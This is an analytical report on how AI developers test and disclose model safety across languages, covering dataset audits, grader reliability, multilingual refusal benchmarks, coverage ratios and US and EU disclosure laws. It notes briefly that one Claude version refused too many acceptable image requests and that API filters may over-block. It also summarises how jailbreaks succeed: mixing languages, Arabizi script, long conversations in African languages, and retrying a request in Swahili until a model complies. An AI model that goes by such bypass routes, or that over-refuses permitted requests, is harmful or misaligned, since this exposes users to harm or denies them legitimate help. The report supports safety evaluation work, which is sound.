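The number of graded answers is a poor substitute for the number of prompts, because developers often run each prompt several times. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* by putting 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages, to 61 model configurations ten times. The repeated runs measure each model's behaviour on those requests very precisely, but provide no information about its behaviour on other requests.

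Anthropic probably translated most of its prompts. When it added Hindi as the test's seventh language in February, it wrote that it now runs "all prompts in Hindi", which implies that the languages share one set. "Handwritten" may therefore apply only to the original prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether people or software translated the prompts, or whether native speakers checked the translations.

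Some of the prompts also contained images. Anthropic mentioned this in February because an early version of Opus 4.6 had declined too many acceptable requests with images. Anthropic gave no separate score for these prompts and did not say which languages they were in.

### An audit in Hausa, Swahili and French

Many developers and researchers use public datasets whose makers advertise a dozen languages or more. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined the contents of such datasets one language at a time. They chose Hausa, Swahili and French to represent low, middle and high levels of digital resources. Their August 2026 audit covers 21 resources, 20 of which they count as separate datasets.

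One audit examined 25 "slices", each the part of a resource in one language: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. For each slice, the auditors filled in 31 fields, including its size, who wrote the text and whether native speakers reviewed it. They checked the answers against the dataset's own paper, its online description and the files anyone could download. They concluded that broad claims of coverage often fail when checked for a single language.

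UbuntuGuard, a benchmark covering ten African languages, offers the clearest comparison. It started from questions that experts had written in English, used AI models to generate policies and conversations from them, and machine-translated the results. It set a minimum translation score of 70 but included Hausa policies that scored only 66.37, while the Swahili policies scored 93.30. Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the problem in Hausa was limited to the policy documents. Translation quality varied even though every language got the same review, in which one native speaker checked 20 samples.

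Other problems are visible only to someone who opens the files or traces the sources:

- The paper on TukaBench, a test of jailbreaks in African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts. The public release had 300.
- A Swahili collection of 101,014 labelled posts merges three older collections. Much the same pool of tweets appears in four of the audited datasets, so a developer that tests on two of them has not run two independent tests.
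- None of the datasets labels self-harm content in Hausa. In Swahili, such prompts exist only as adaptations of material from another language, which may miss the indirect ways Swahili speakers talk about suicide.

Languages with more digital text did not always have better safety data. Interest in an election led native speakers to write misinformation data in Swahili, while the French misinformation data are all translations. The auditors found that only two of their six types of problem became steadily worse from French to Swahili to Hausa: where the text came from, and whether outsiders could get and use the data.

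The auditors had one person rate each slice and did not measure how often a second person would have agreed. They found datasets by following citations, so they may have missed good ones. Anthropic uses its own prompts, so the audit doesn't describe the Opus 5 test. But it does show that including Hausa in a list of languages can be weak evidence of meaningful testing in Hausa. Onuoha and colleagues want developers to give the size, origin and verification status of the data for each language they make a safety claim about.

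### One language name, several ways of writing

Even a well-documented test in Arabic may not cover how people type the language. Yong and colleagues cite a study in which models responded safely to requests in standard Arabic script but not to requests in Arabizi, which writes Arabic in Latin letters and is common in online chat. They also cite several studies in which mixing languages within one request bypassed a model's safeguards.

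The datasets Onuoha and colleagues audited have similar gaps. All the Hausa data are in Latin letters, although people also write Hausa in Ajami, a script derived from Arabic. Mixed language is better represented. In one collection of political tweets counted as Swahili, 6,345 entries mix Swahili and English and 211 are in Swahili alone. These tweets may be closer to how people write online than formal translations would be, but a good result on them is only weak evidence of how a model would handle a letter written entirely in Swahili.

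Anthropic's list distinguishes Mandarin from other Chinese languages but gives only the names of the other six languages. Readers can't tell whether the Hindi prompts include Hindi in Latin letters or the Arabic prompts include any dialect. A developer could make this clear by adding a few words to the list, such as "Arabic (standard, Arabic script)".

### Checking the grader in each language

An AI grader can change which language looks safest if it misses more harm in one language than in another, as may have happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in Hindi. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4% of requests in both English and Hindi, and the grader catches 95% of them in English but only 70% in Hindi. The published scores would be 96.2% harmless in English and 97.2% in Hindi. That one-point difference would come entirely from the grader, yet it is as large as many of the differences between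 languages reported in Anthropic's tables.

Researchers check a grader by having people label some of the same answers. Simple agreement can be misleading when nearly all answers are safe, so they often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two graders each call 95% of answers safe, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance alone, so 93% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.26.

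Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their grader and had two people label 300 answers, 30 in each of ten languages. The kappa was between 0.80 and 0.83, which is high. But only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali checks involved native speakers. The evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other non-English languages, so a translation error could lead them to the wrong label. In a separate English check, kappa averaged 0.959. The grader therefore seems good in general, but the evidence is strongest for English and much weaker for Javanese or Swahili.

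In a test exercise by an international network of government AI institutes, AI graders differed most from human ones in Hindi, Telugu and Swahili, according to Onuoha and colleagues. This raises a more specific concern about Anthropic's test, which includes Hindi among its seven languages. However, the exercise covered agents handling fraud and sensitive information, so the result may not carry over to single harmful requests.

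Human labels need checking too. Only six of the 25 slices in the audit came with a figure for how well human annotators agreed in that language. The lowest, a kappa of 0.13, was for a Kenyan dataset whose makers had taken unusual care and recruited local fact-checkers. The auditors suspect the problem was the categories, which required annotators to distinguish between derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. An AI grader's score for the same material means little if trained local readers can't agree on what counts as dangerous.

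### Whether models behave worse outside English

Missing detail matters less if models behave equally well in every language. The July 2026 benchmark *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) compares 14 models on English prompts alone and on English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese prompts together. It has two prompts per language for each of 335 risks, or 2,680 in total. A refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0.

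The combined score includes English, so it understates the difference between English and the other languages. The last column below shows the average without English, which is approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | English | All four languages | Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
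| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The score fell by 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.07 for Qwen3-235B, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no difference. The strongest models may have little or no language gap left, or the test may have been too easy for them and its languages too well resourced to show one. Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese all have plenty of text online, and a model that handles them safely may still do badly in Hausa.

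The two perfect scores come from filters on the companies' APIs, which blocked every prompt before it reached GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. The scores show that the filters recognised these prompts in four languages, which is useful because developers seldom publish tests of such safeguards by language. But they don't show how either model would have answered. The benchmark also contains no acceptable requests, so the filters may have scored perfectly by blocking too much.

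Among the 12 models that answered for themselves, scores fell by an average of 0.03. With 670 English prompts, a score near 0.6 has a margin of error of up to about 0.04, so many of the small changes may be noise. The falls for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen are less likely to be noise. But an AI model translated the prompts and another graded the answers, with no reported check of the grader in each language. The benchmark also pools its three other languages into one score. If Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well in two of them as in English, its score in the third would be only 0.17.

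Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of languages in May 2026: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Most of the models they name are small or cheap ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They wanted to separate the possible reasons for an unsafe answer, so they fitted a model of the kind that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of each question:

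P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The terms are:

- θ, the model's general ability to answer safely
- δ, how much safer or less safe that model is in the language than in English
- β, how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder the language is for all models
- τ, any extra difficulty of that particular request in that language
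- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

If α is 1 and the part in square brackets equals 2, the chance of a safe answer is 88%. An extra difficulty of 1 for a particular request in Thai would lower it to 73%, even if the model is otherwise just as safe in Thai. High values of τ were most common for physical harms such as theft and weapons. Overall translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values. A developer that published results only by language would miss these problems, because they affect individual requests.

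In the study, 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest failure rate in English, so models aren't always safest in that language. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The study found that Grok misunderstanding the Bengali requests explained very little of this difference. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

The figure of 22 overstates how common the reversal is because it includes several configurations of the same model. The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations, and two of the five Claude configurations. The pattern depends more on the developer's training than on a general rule about languages. Because of the reversal, a pooled score can make a model look safer than it is for English speakers, as it did slightly for Claude Opus 4.6.

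Models also answered less consistently in languages with fewer resources, refusing a request on one attempt and complying on the next. A test that runs each prompt once is therefore less reliable in Swahili than in English, and someone who keeps trying in Swahili may eventually get an answer the test never recorded.

The evidence makes a severe hidden failure in one of Opus 5's seven languages unlikely, at least for single requests. It is much weaker for languages outside the seven and for other kinds of test. RedVox, for example, found about twice as many unsafe answers in four other European languages as in English when requests came with audio.

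Long conversations are a particular concern. Onuoha and colleagues describe a 2023 model that gave unsafe answers to about 83% of jailbreak attempts in Swahili. In a 2026 follow-up with newer commercial models, Marx and Dunaiski found that single translated requests had largely stopped working as jailbreaks, but longer conversations in African languages still produced harmful answers in about 42 to 71% of cases, depending on the model and language. These rates were similar to those in English, so the gap between languages may have narrowed even though the risk remains.

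## How far tested coverage falls short of advertised coverage

Few developers report safety work in more than one language. In 2025, Yong and colleagues found such reports for five of 24 leading chatbots, and a 2026 audit by researchers at Microsoft Research India and IIT Gandhinagar found them for four of 23 releases. Neither group measured how many of a model's supported languages its developer had tested. For typed requests, the developers' own documents show testing in 40% of Claude's supported languages, on the most practical reading of "supported", and in none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's. OpenAI and Google may have tested some languages, but their documents don't name any.

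### What the audits counted

Yong and colleagues examined the top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. Of these models, 24 had a system report, and 20 of those had wide multilingual support. Only five of the 24 (21%) reported multilingual safety training and red teaming. If all five were among the 20 multilingual models, they made up 25% of that group.

They also surveyed academic papers, and the results suggest that a safety document that doesn't mention language is probably about English alone. They collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and discarded the 28% that had nothing to do with the safety of language models. Their chart shows 169 papers on English alone and 49 on another language or several. Of the English-only papers, 50.6%, or about 85, never mention English, while all the papers on other languages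 name them. Pairs of annotators labelled some of the same papers to check the labels' reliability, and their agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.80.

When researchers don't name the language they used, it is nearly always English. Google's Gemini cards don't fit this pattern, because they report a test "across multiple languages" without naming them, which none of the 49 papers did.

Yong and colleagues describe the gap between English and other languages as widening. The gap grew from five papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the share of papers covering only English fell from 86% to 77%. Because there were only seven papers in 2020, the fall is weak evidence that coverage of other languages has improved, though it gives no evidence that coverage has declined.

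The later audit is part of *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, by Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues. They read the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 releases from 2024 to 2026 (15 open-weight and eight closed). They found multilingual safety tests reported for four releases, from only two developers: Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Cohere (Tiny Aya and Command A).

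Uppadhyay and colleagues also gave each release a transparency score from 0 to 5, with one point for each of these:

- disclosing which languages are in the training data
- reporting any multilingual benchmark
- listing the languages evaluated
- naming a method for detecting contamination, which happens when test questions leak into the training data
- reporting the results of a contamination check.

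Open-weight releases averaged 2.47 out of a possible five points, and closed releases averaged 0.75. Only one of the eight closed releases listed its evaluation languages, compared with 11 of the 15 open-weight releases.

None of the five points is for safety testing, so a low score doesn't mean that a developer neglects it. Developers reported multilingual safety tests for two of the eight closed models and two of the 15 open-weight models, which include both of Cohere's. These numbers are too small to make much of the difference, but they don't support the idea that open-weight developers are also ahead on safety reporting.

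### Checking the audit against the documents

Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that the developers of the other 19 models either tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests. Some of the documents seem to contradict this conclusion.

Meta published safety results in eight languages for Llama 3.1. The audit refers only to "Llama-3", without specifying the version, but the researchers test Llama 3.1 8B for contamination elsewhere in the paper, so they may well have meant 3.1. If so, they were wrong about Meta. Yong and colleagues cite Meta's 2024 Llama 3 paper, along with documents from Cohere and OpenAI, as examples of multilingual safety work.

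Google reports a multilingual test for Gemini 3 Pro but doesn't name the languages. The audit's discussion of individual models doesn't mention Gemini or explain how the researchers treated such tests. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, within the period they covered. If it was one of the eight closed models, they must have counted its test as no multilingual test. That is a defensible way to score disclosure, because the Gemini card doesn't tell a customer in Warsaw whether Google tested Polish, but it would be false as a statement about what Google tested. A separate category for unnamed languages would have avoided the problem.

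An audit of release documents can also miss tests that a developer publishes elsewhere. DeepSeek described its 50-language test of R1 in a supplement to a journal article, months after it released the model. Cohere's *Aya 23 technical report* lists the model's 23 evaluation languages, but the safety results that Kanepajs and colleagues attribute to the 8B version come from Cohere's separate red-teaming dataset. Those results cover six of the dataset's eight languages, presumably all except Filipino and Serbian, the only two that are not among Aya 23's 23 languages.

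Four is therefore best read as a minimum. If Llama 3.1 and Gemini were both in the sample, adding them would raise the count to six of 23, or 26%.

### Why the two counts are not a trend

The figures do not establish a trend from 2025 to 2026. The uncorrected share falls slightly, from 21% (five of 24 models) to 17% (four of 23), but the corrected 2026 share is 26%, which would be a rise. Reclassifying one model changes either year's share by about four points.

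The researchers also counted different activities. Yong and colleagues looked for safety training and red teaming, while Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for safety tests. A developer could qualify for the 2025 count by hiring red teamers who speak 45 languages, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, without publishing a test result in any of them. It could qualify only for the later count if it published refusal scores in seven languages but didn't describe its training.

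The samples differ too. One consists of models near the top of Chatbot Arena, which are large, popular chatbots. The 2026 sample also includes models from BharatGen and Sarvam, two Indian developers with far smaller budgets than Google or OpenAI. The samples may also overlap, because the 2026 audit goes back to 2024. Measuring a trend would require applying one definition to the same developers' documents every year.

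The later audit, which Microsoft lists under April 2026, predates the release of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### What general transparency scores leave out

The best-known yearly measure of openness doesn't fill the gap. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. One indicator asks for the mix of languages in the training data. Five concern risks, and ask whether the developer:

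- disclosed the risks it considered
- evaluated them before release and published the results
- released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the evaluation
- named the outside bodies that tested the model before release
- named the parties it contracted to evaluate risks.

None of those five definitions mentions language, so a developer could satisfy them all by testing only in English. Readers could tell the language from any prompts released to meet the indicator on code and prompts, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their tests.

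The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google six and Anthropic five. The index changed many of its indicators that year, and its team collected the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic, that had not submitted a report. Some of the fall may therefore reflect a harder test, but part of it is real, because a few companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, published its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

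The index also complicates the comparison between open-weight and closed models, because companies that publish a model's weights don't necessarily publish much else. Among the companies that release open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, which is below the average for all 13 companies.

*EvalCards* (2025) proposes a better template, a standard summary of a model's tests with a field for "languages evaluated", and applies it to versions of OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Gemini Flash 2.0. One of the completed cards lists 63 languages. But the field covers the model's evaluations in general, while capability and safety results have separate sections. A reader could easily assume the 63 languages were tested for safety when they came from an exam. Repeating the field in the safety section would prevent this.

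### Coverage by developer

The table applies the coverage measure to text, images and speech. It uses Claude Opus 5 for Anthropic because voice mode offers Opus models but not Fable, the more expensive line. For OpenAI's speech coverage, it uses GPT-Live-1, the voice model behind ChatGPT. Google and Anthropic have since released Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2. The supported languages come from the companies' current lists, and the calculation assumes that each list applies to images as well as text.

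| Developer and model | Supported languages | Named in text safety tests | Named for images | Named for speech | Text coverage | Coverage of all three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 15 with published scores; 10 in voice mode | 7, of which 6 are among the 15 | None | None | 40% | 6 of 40 pairs (15%) |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Live-1 | 60, from ChatGPT's menus | None | None | None | 0% | 0 of 180 pairs |
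| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 109 | None; "multiple languages" | None | None | 0% | 0 of 327 pairs |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 8 | Not an input | Not an input | 100% | 8 of 8 pairs |

The table includes Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, because it is the last Meta model with known safety results by language. It omits Meta's Muse Spark and xAI's Grok because calculating the ratio requires the number of languages each model supports. Google's cloud service sells both models, but its release notes don't include that number. Meta and xAI may publish it elsewhere.

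Google's zero is the least certain figure in the table. The card refers to "multiple languages", which must mean at least two, so Google tested between 2% and 100% of its 109 languages in text. If Google published the list, it could move from the bottom of the table to the top without running any new tests.

OpenAI's coverage would still be zero if we counted every language ChatGPT can write in, rather than only those in its menus, because the numerator is zero. Google's coverage would also stay at zero if we counted video and PDF documents, which would raise its total from 327 language-input pairs to 545.

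Anthropic's figure depends heavily on what "supported" means:

| Meaning of "supported" for Claude | Languages | Also in the refusal test | Text coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus in the Claude app | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Published exam scores | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| The 109 languages Google lists for Gemini | 109 | 7 | 6% |
| "Most world languages", taken literally | More than 3,500 | 7 | Under 0.2% |

The two narrow readings happen to give the same result. The third compares Anthropic with Google more fairly, since Claude can probably handle most of the languages on Google's list. Even on that reading, Anthropic is the only one of the three developers of hosted models with tested coverage above zero. Weighting languages by number of speakers would raise Anthropic's figure, because its seven languages include English and Mandarin, which each have more than 1.1 billion speakers, including second-language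 speakers.

The 40% applies only to single-request tests. Anthropic names no languages for long conversations, red teaming, dangerous capabilities or instructions hidden on screens, so its coverage of each is zero. A hospital that wants to know how Claude behaves over 20 messages with a distressed patient in Seoul can't use the 40%, even though Korean is one of the seven languages.

Anthropic scores zero for speech, but its text results probably give some evidence about the safety of its voice mode too. Counting spoken English, French, Hindi and Korean on that basis would raise its total to 10 of 40 pairs, or 25%. Smaller developers don't fill the gap. *RedVox* (2026) surveyed 38 speech models and found documented safety tests in named languages for only 11, and most of those tests were in English alone.

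### Large languages that the hosted developers don't name

Spanish is the most striking omission. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer their products in Spanish, but none of them names it in the safety tests in the table. The same is true of German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Portuguese. The Claude app offers all six languages in its menus and voice mode. Bengali is a slightly weaker case, because Anthropic publishes an exam score for it but offers no Bengali menus.

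Meta tested Llama 3.1 for safety in Spanish, German, Italian and Portuguese. But no model in the table has a named safety test for Japanese, Indonesian or Bengali, which are all widely spoken.

At least for the European languages and Japanese, there is more evidence about safety than developers' failure to name the languages they tested would suggest. AIR-BENCH Live covers Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and RedVox covers German, Italian and Spanish. Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters did well in AIR-BENCH Live, so it would be surprising if Claude or ChatGPT turned out to be very unsafe in Spanish. But outside researchers can test only what the public can access, usually with far fewer prompts than developers use, and they often publish after customers have started to use the model.

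Anthropic could close much of this gap without running more prompts. Adding the six languages to its refusal test would bring coverage of the app's menus to 100% and coverage of the 15 languages with exam scores to 80%, leaving out only Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. The API test for Opus 5 seems to have used about 53,000 graded answers, which would still give each language about 4,000 if they were spread over 13 languages instead of seven.

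Translating the existing prompts would raise the ratio but would not find every weakness. The Frontier Model Forum warns developers against treating multilingual evaluation as translation alone, noting that a model's behaviour can also change with dialect, with transliteration, or when someone mixes languages in one message. Spanish tests could include prompts written in Mexico and Argentina as well as Spain, and some in the mixture of Spanish and English that many people in the United States use.

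### What changed from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, developers described their limits in general terms. OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested GPT-4's safety measures mostly in English, and Meta restricted Llama 2 to English. Llama 2 had full coverage by the coverage measure because Meta tested the one language it supported.

With Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta expanded both its advertised and its safety-tested languages from one to eight. For Llama 4, it increased the number of advertised languages to twelve but stopped publishing refusal scores by language.

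The list of languages Google advertises for Gemini grew much faster than the information it published about safety testing in those languages. The comparable part of the list more than tripled between 2024 and 2026. By November 2025, Google's model cards had a row for multilingual safety, which is more than GPT-4's card offered. A year later, the published cards with that row still don't name the languages.

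Anthropic improved the most, then undid part of that improvement. It added Hindi in February 2026, bringing its total to seven languages, and published separate scores for each in February and April. By the summer it had gone back to pooling scores across languages. It still named the languages, so its coverage ratio stayed the same, but readers learned less about each one.

Claude's voice mode expanded from English only in May 2025 to ten languages in July 2026. If the 15 supported text languages and the six tested ones had stayed constant over that time, coverage of text and speech together would have fallen from 38% (6 of 16 pairs of language and input type) to 24% (6 of 25), because the expansion added nine supported pairs and no named tests.

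Outside pressure has grown since 2025. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) recommended that policymakers support multilingual transparency from model providers. Uppadhyay and colleagues call for a standard card that would require developers to disclose their test datasets for each language. They also cite the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments from the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, which include a promise to strengthen multilingual evaluations. The wording they quote is about making AI effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", so a developer could satisfy it with another translated exam, the kind of multilingual test it is already most likely to publish.

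## What laws and reporting standards ask developers to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the largest AI models to publish the languages each model supports. None of these laws requires developers to name the languages they used in safety tests. The European Union asks which types of input a model accepts, but its documentation lists don't mention languages. An industry body recommended much fuller disclosure in July 2026. In the following two months, the system cards for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra gave no safety scores by language.

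### Three state laws with the same list

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Small speech models such as Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal almost certainly fall below that threshold. The statute, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a "transparency report" with every new or substantially modified model. The report must give:

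- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the types of output it supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

The list does not include types of input, so a developer whose model accepts photos, speech and video but produces only text can comply by reporting "text". The duty also applies to the model, not to the product around it. Claude speaks to users in voice mode, but Opus 5 produces only text, so a complete report on Opus 5 could omit speech.

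Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't require developers to disclose which languages they assessed these risks in.

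Most of the harms in Anthropic's seven-language refusal test, such as disordered eating, are outside this definition, so the law doesn't require Anthropic to report that test, the only one for which it names languages. The law does require summaries of the weapons and cyber assessments, but Anthropic doesn't name the languages used in those.

The definition also excludes information that is already public "in a substantially similar form". The statute doesn't specify whether a translation counts. Someone who reads only Thai may get little use from a laboratory method in an English textbook, but a model that explains it in Thai could make a real difference to them.

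Two other provisions could indirectly cover test languages. Developers may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company reported that its classifier blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, without disclosing that it had tested the classifier only in English, the omission might well be misleading. However, the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A developer that promised in its framework to test classifiers in 20 languages would be legally required to do so.

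New York copied California's list of disclosures almost word for word when it rewrote its RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Later violations can carry a penalty of up to $3 million, while California caps each penalty at $1 million.

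New York also gave a new state office the power to write rules, and the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to ask developers to report which languages they test in, without a new law. From 2028, it must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same disclosures and also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The format requirement doesn't apply to the list of supported languages.

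From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with these disclosure duties, among others. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit. These auditors may be the first outsiders who have to decide whether "multilingual" is an adequate description of the languages a model supports.

### What the European Union asks for

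The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare two sets of documents, one for regulators and a shorter one for companies that build on the model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's reports are public, while the European disclosures go directly to regulators.

Annexes XI and XII of the Act require the documents to state the type and format of a model's inputs and outputs, but not to list the languages it supports. Annex XI also requires the "main characteristics" of the data used in training and testing. It doesn't mention the language of safety tests, but that is arguably a main characteristic, so a regulator could ask for it. For the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the developer's evaluations,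 their results and any adversarial testing.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Its documentation form has fields for input and output types. Under its safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk send the EU's AI Office a report on their risk assessments. They publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce those risks. A developer could therefore tell the AI Office which languages it tested without telling its customers.

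| Rule | Supported languages | Types of input | Types of output | Languages of safety tests | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Required | Not required | Required | Not required | The public |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Required | Not required | Required | Not required | The public |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 2027 | Required | Not required | Required | Not required | The public |
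| EU AI Act, Annexes XI and XII | Not mentioned | Required | Required | Not mentioned | Regulators and companies that build on the model |

Together, the American and European rules ask developers to disclose which languages and which input types a model supports, but not which languages it supports for each input type. The disclosures are therefore not enough to count the model's supported pairs of language and input type. No developer has to publish how many of those pairs it tested.

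### How developers answer

All three states let a developer meet its disclosure duties with a system card that contains the required information. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes the model as multilingual but doesn't list its languages. The statutes require "the languages supported by the frontier model", which most readers would take to mean the languages' names. But the statutes don't define "supported" or specify how much detail to give. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach".

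Anthropic's Transparency Hub covers types of input, which California doesn't ask developers to disclose, but omits languages, which California does ask for. Anthropic may state the languages in the full cards, and the law doesn't require it to repeat them in a summary.

Developers can name specific languages, as Meta did when it listed 12 for Llama 4. Google could do the same by copying the 109 languages from its cloud documentation into its model cards.

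A legal duty to list supported languages may also encourage developers to keep the list short. A short list is a poor guide to where harm might occur if people use the model in many more languages. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* gives the example of Mistral, which claimed to support only a handful of languages, although multilingual users relied on its models more than on some explicitly multilingual ones.

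### Voluntary commitments and the industry's own advice

The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 include a promise to strengthen multilingual evaluation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they also recognise the need to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. A developer could build and run such an evaluation without publishing a score.

The Forum's own brief, published on July 7, 2026, is more specific about reporting. It advises developers to break results down rather than rely on a single aggregate score. The breakdown should cover language, dialect or script where relevant, type of harm, the method used to draw out the harmful answer, and how much the human or automated raters disagreed. A reader could then see, for example, that a model refuses direct requests about malware in Hindi but answers them when someone mixes Hindi and English.

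The Forum also wants developers to validate AI graders separately in each language and cultural context before relying on them. It cites a joint testing exercise led by Singapore, in which government bodies translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The automated grades differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so developers can't assume a grader is reliable just because a language is well resourced.

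No developer can test 7,000 languages in depth, so the Forum suggests sorting them into tiers:

| Tier | Languages | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Full | High priority, chosen by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources | Full evaluation |
| Basic | Additional languages | Basic evaluation |
| Minimum | Low-resource languages | A minimum level of safety, plus targeted research |

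For Claude, the full tier could reasonably contain the ten languages in the app's menu plus Arabic, Mandarin and Russian, which are already in the refusal test. The basic tier could contain Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, for which Anthropic publishes exam scores. Every other language Claude can write would belong in the minimum tier. A customer in Nairobi would learn more from the published tiers than from a claim to support "most world languages".

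The brief also recommends that multilingual tests include images with text in the target language, such as a page of laboratory notes or a diagram of a computer network. It proposes a standard datasheet for each test, which would state the threat the test is meant to measure, what people could do without the model, any cultural assumptions and the restrictions on handling the material. Developers would publish the method and overall results in each language but keep the prompts private.

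Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all belong to the Forum, but their later cards follow little of this advice. Anthropic released the Opus 5 card 17 days after the brief, probably too soon to change it much. It had eight weeks before the Fable 5.1 card, which still pools results from the seven languages. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra came out two days later and doesn't name the languages of its main safety tests. Both companies report results by type of harm and separate ordinary requests from deliberate attacks, but they already did so before the brief.

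The Forum wrote its advice for tests on weapons and advanced cyberattacks. These tests take longer to redesign than a refusal test, and a few months is a short time to do it.

### Proposals for stricter rules

Researchers have proposed both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Kanepajs and colleagues want the EU to require developers of models with systemic risk to report how capable each model is in each of the 24 official EU languages, and how easily attackers can jailbreak it in any natural language. The AI Office would enforce the requirement, and outside auditors would have more access to the model than ordinary users do.

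The proposal's reports on capabilities and jailbreaks cover different languages because they serve different people. According to the paper, English is the first mother tongue of about 2% of people in the EU. The languages with the least web text account for only about 0.5%, so a capability report could omit them and still be useful to nearly everyone. A jailbreak report needs to include them to be useful, because an attacker can choose a language that hardly any customers speak.

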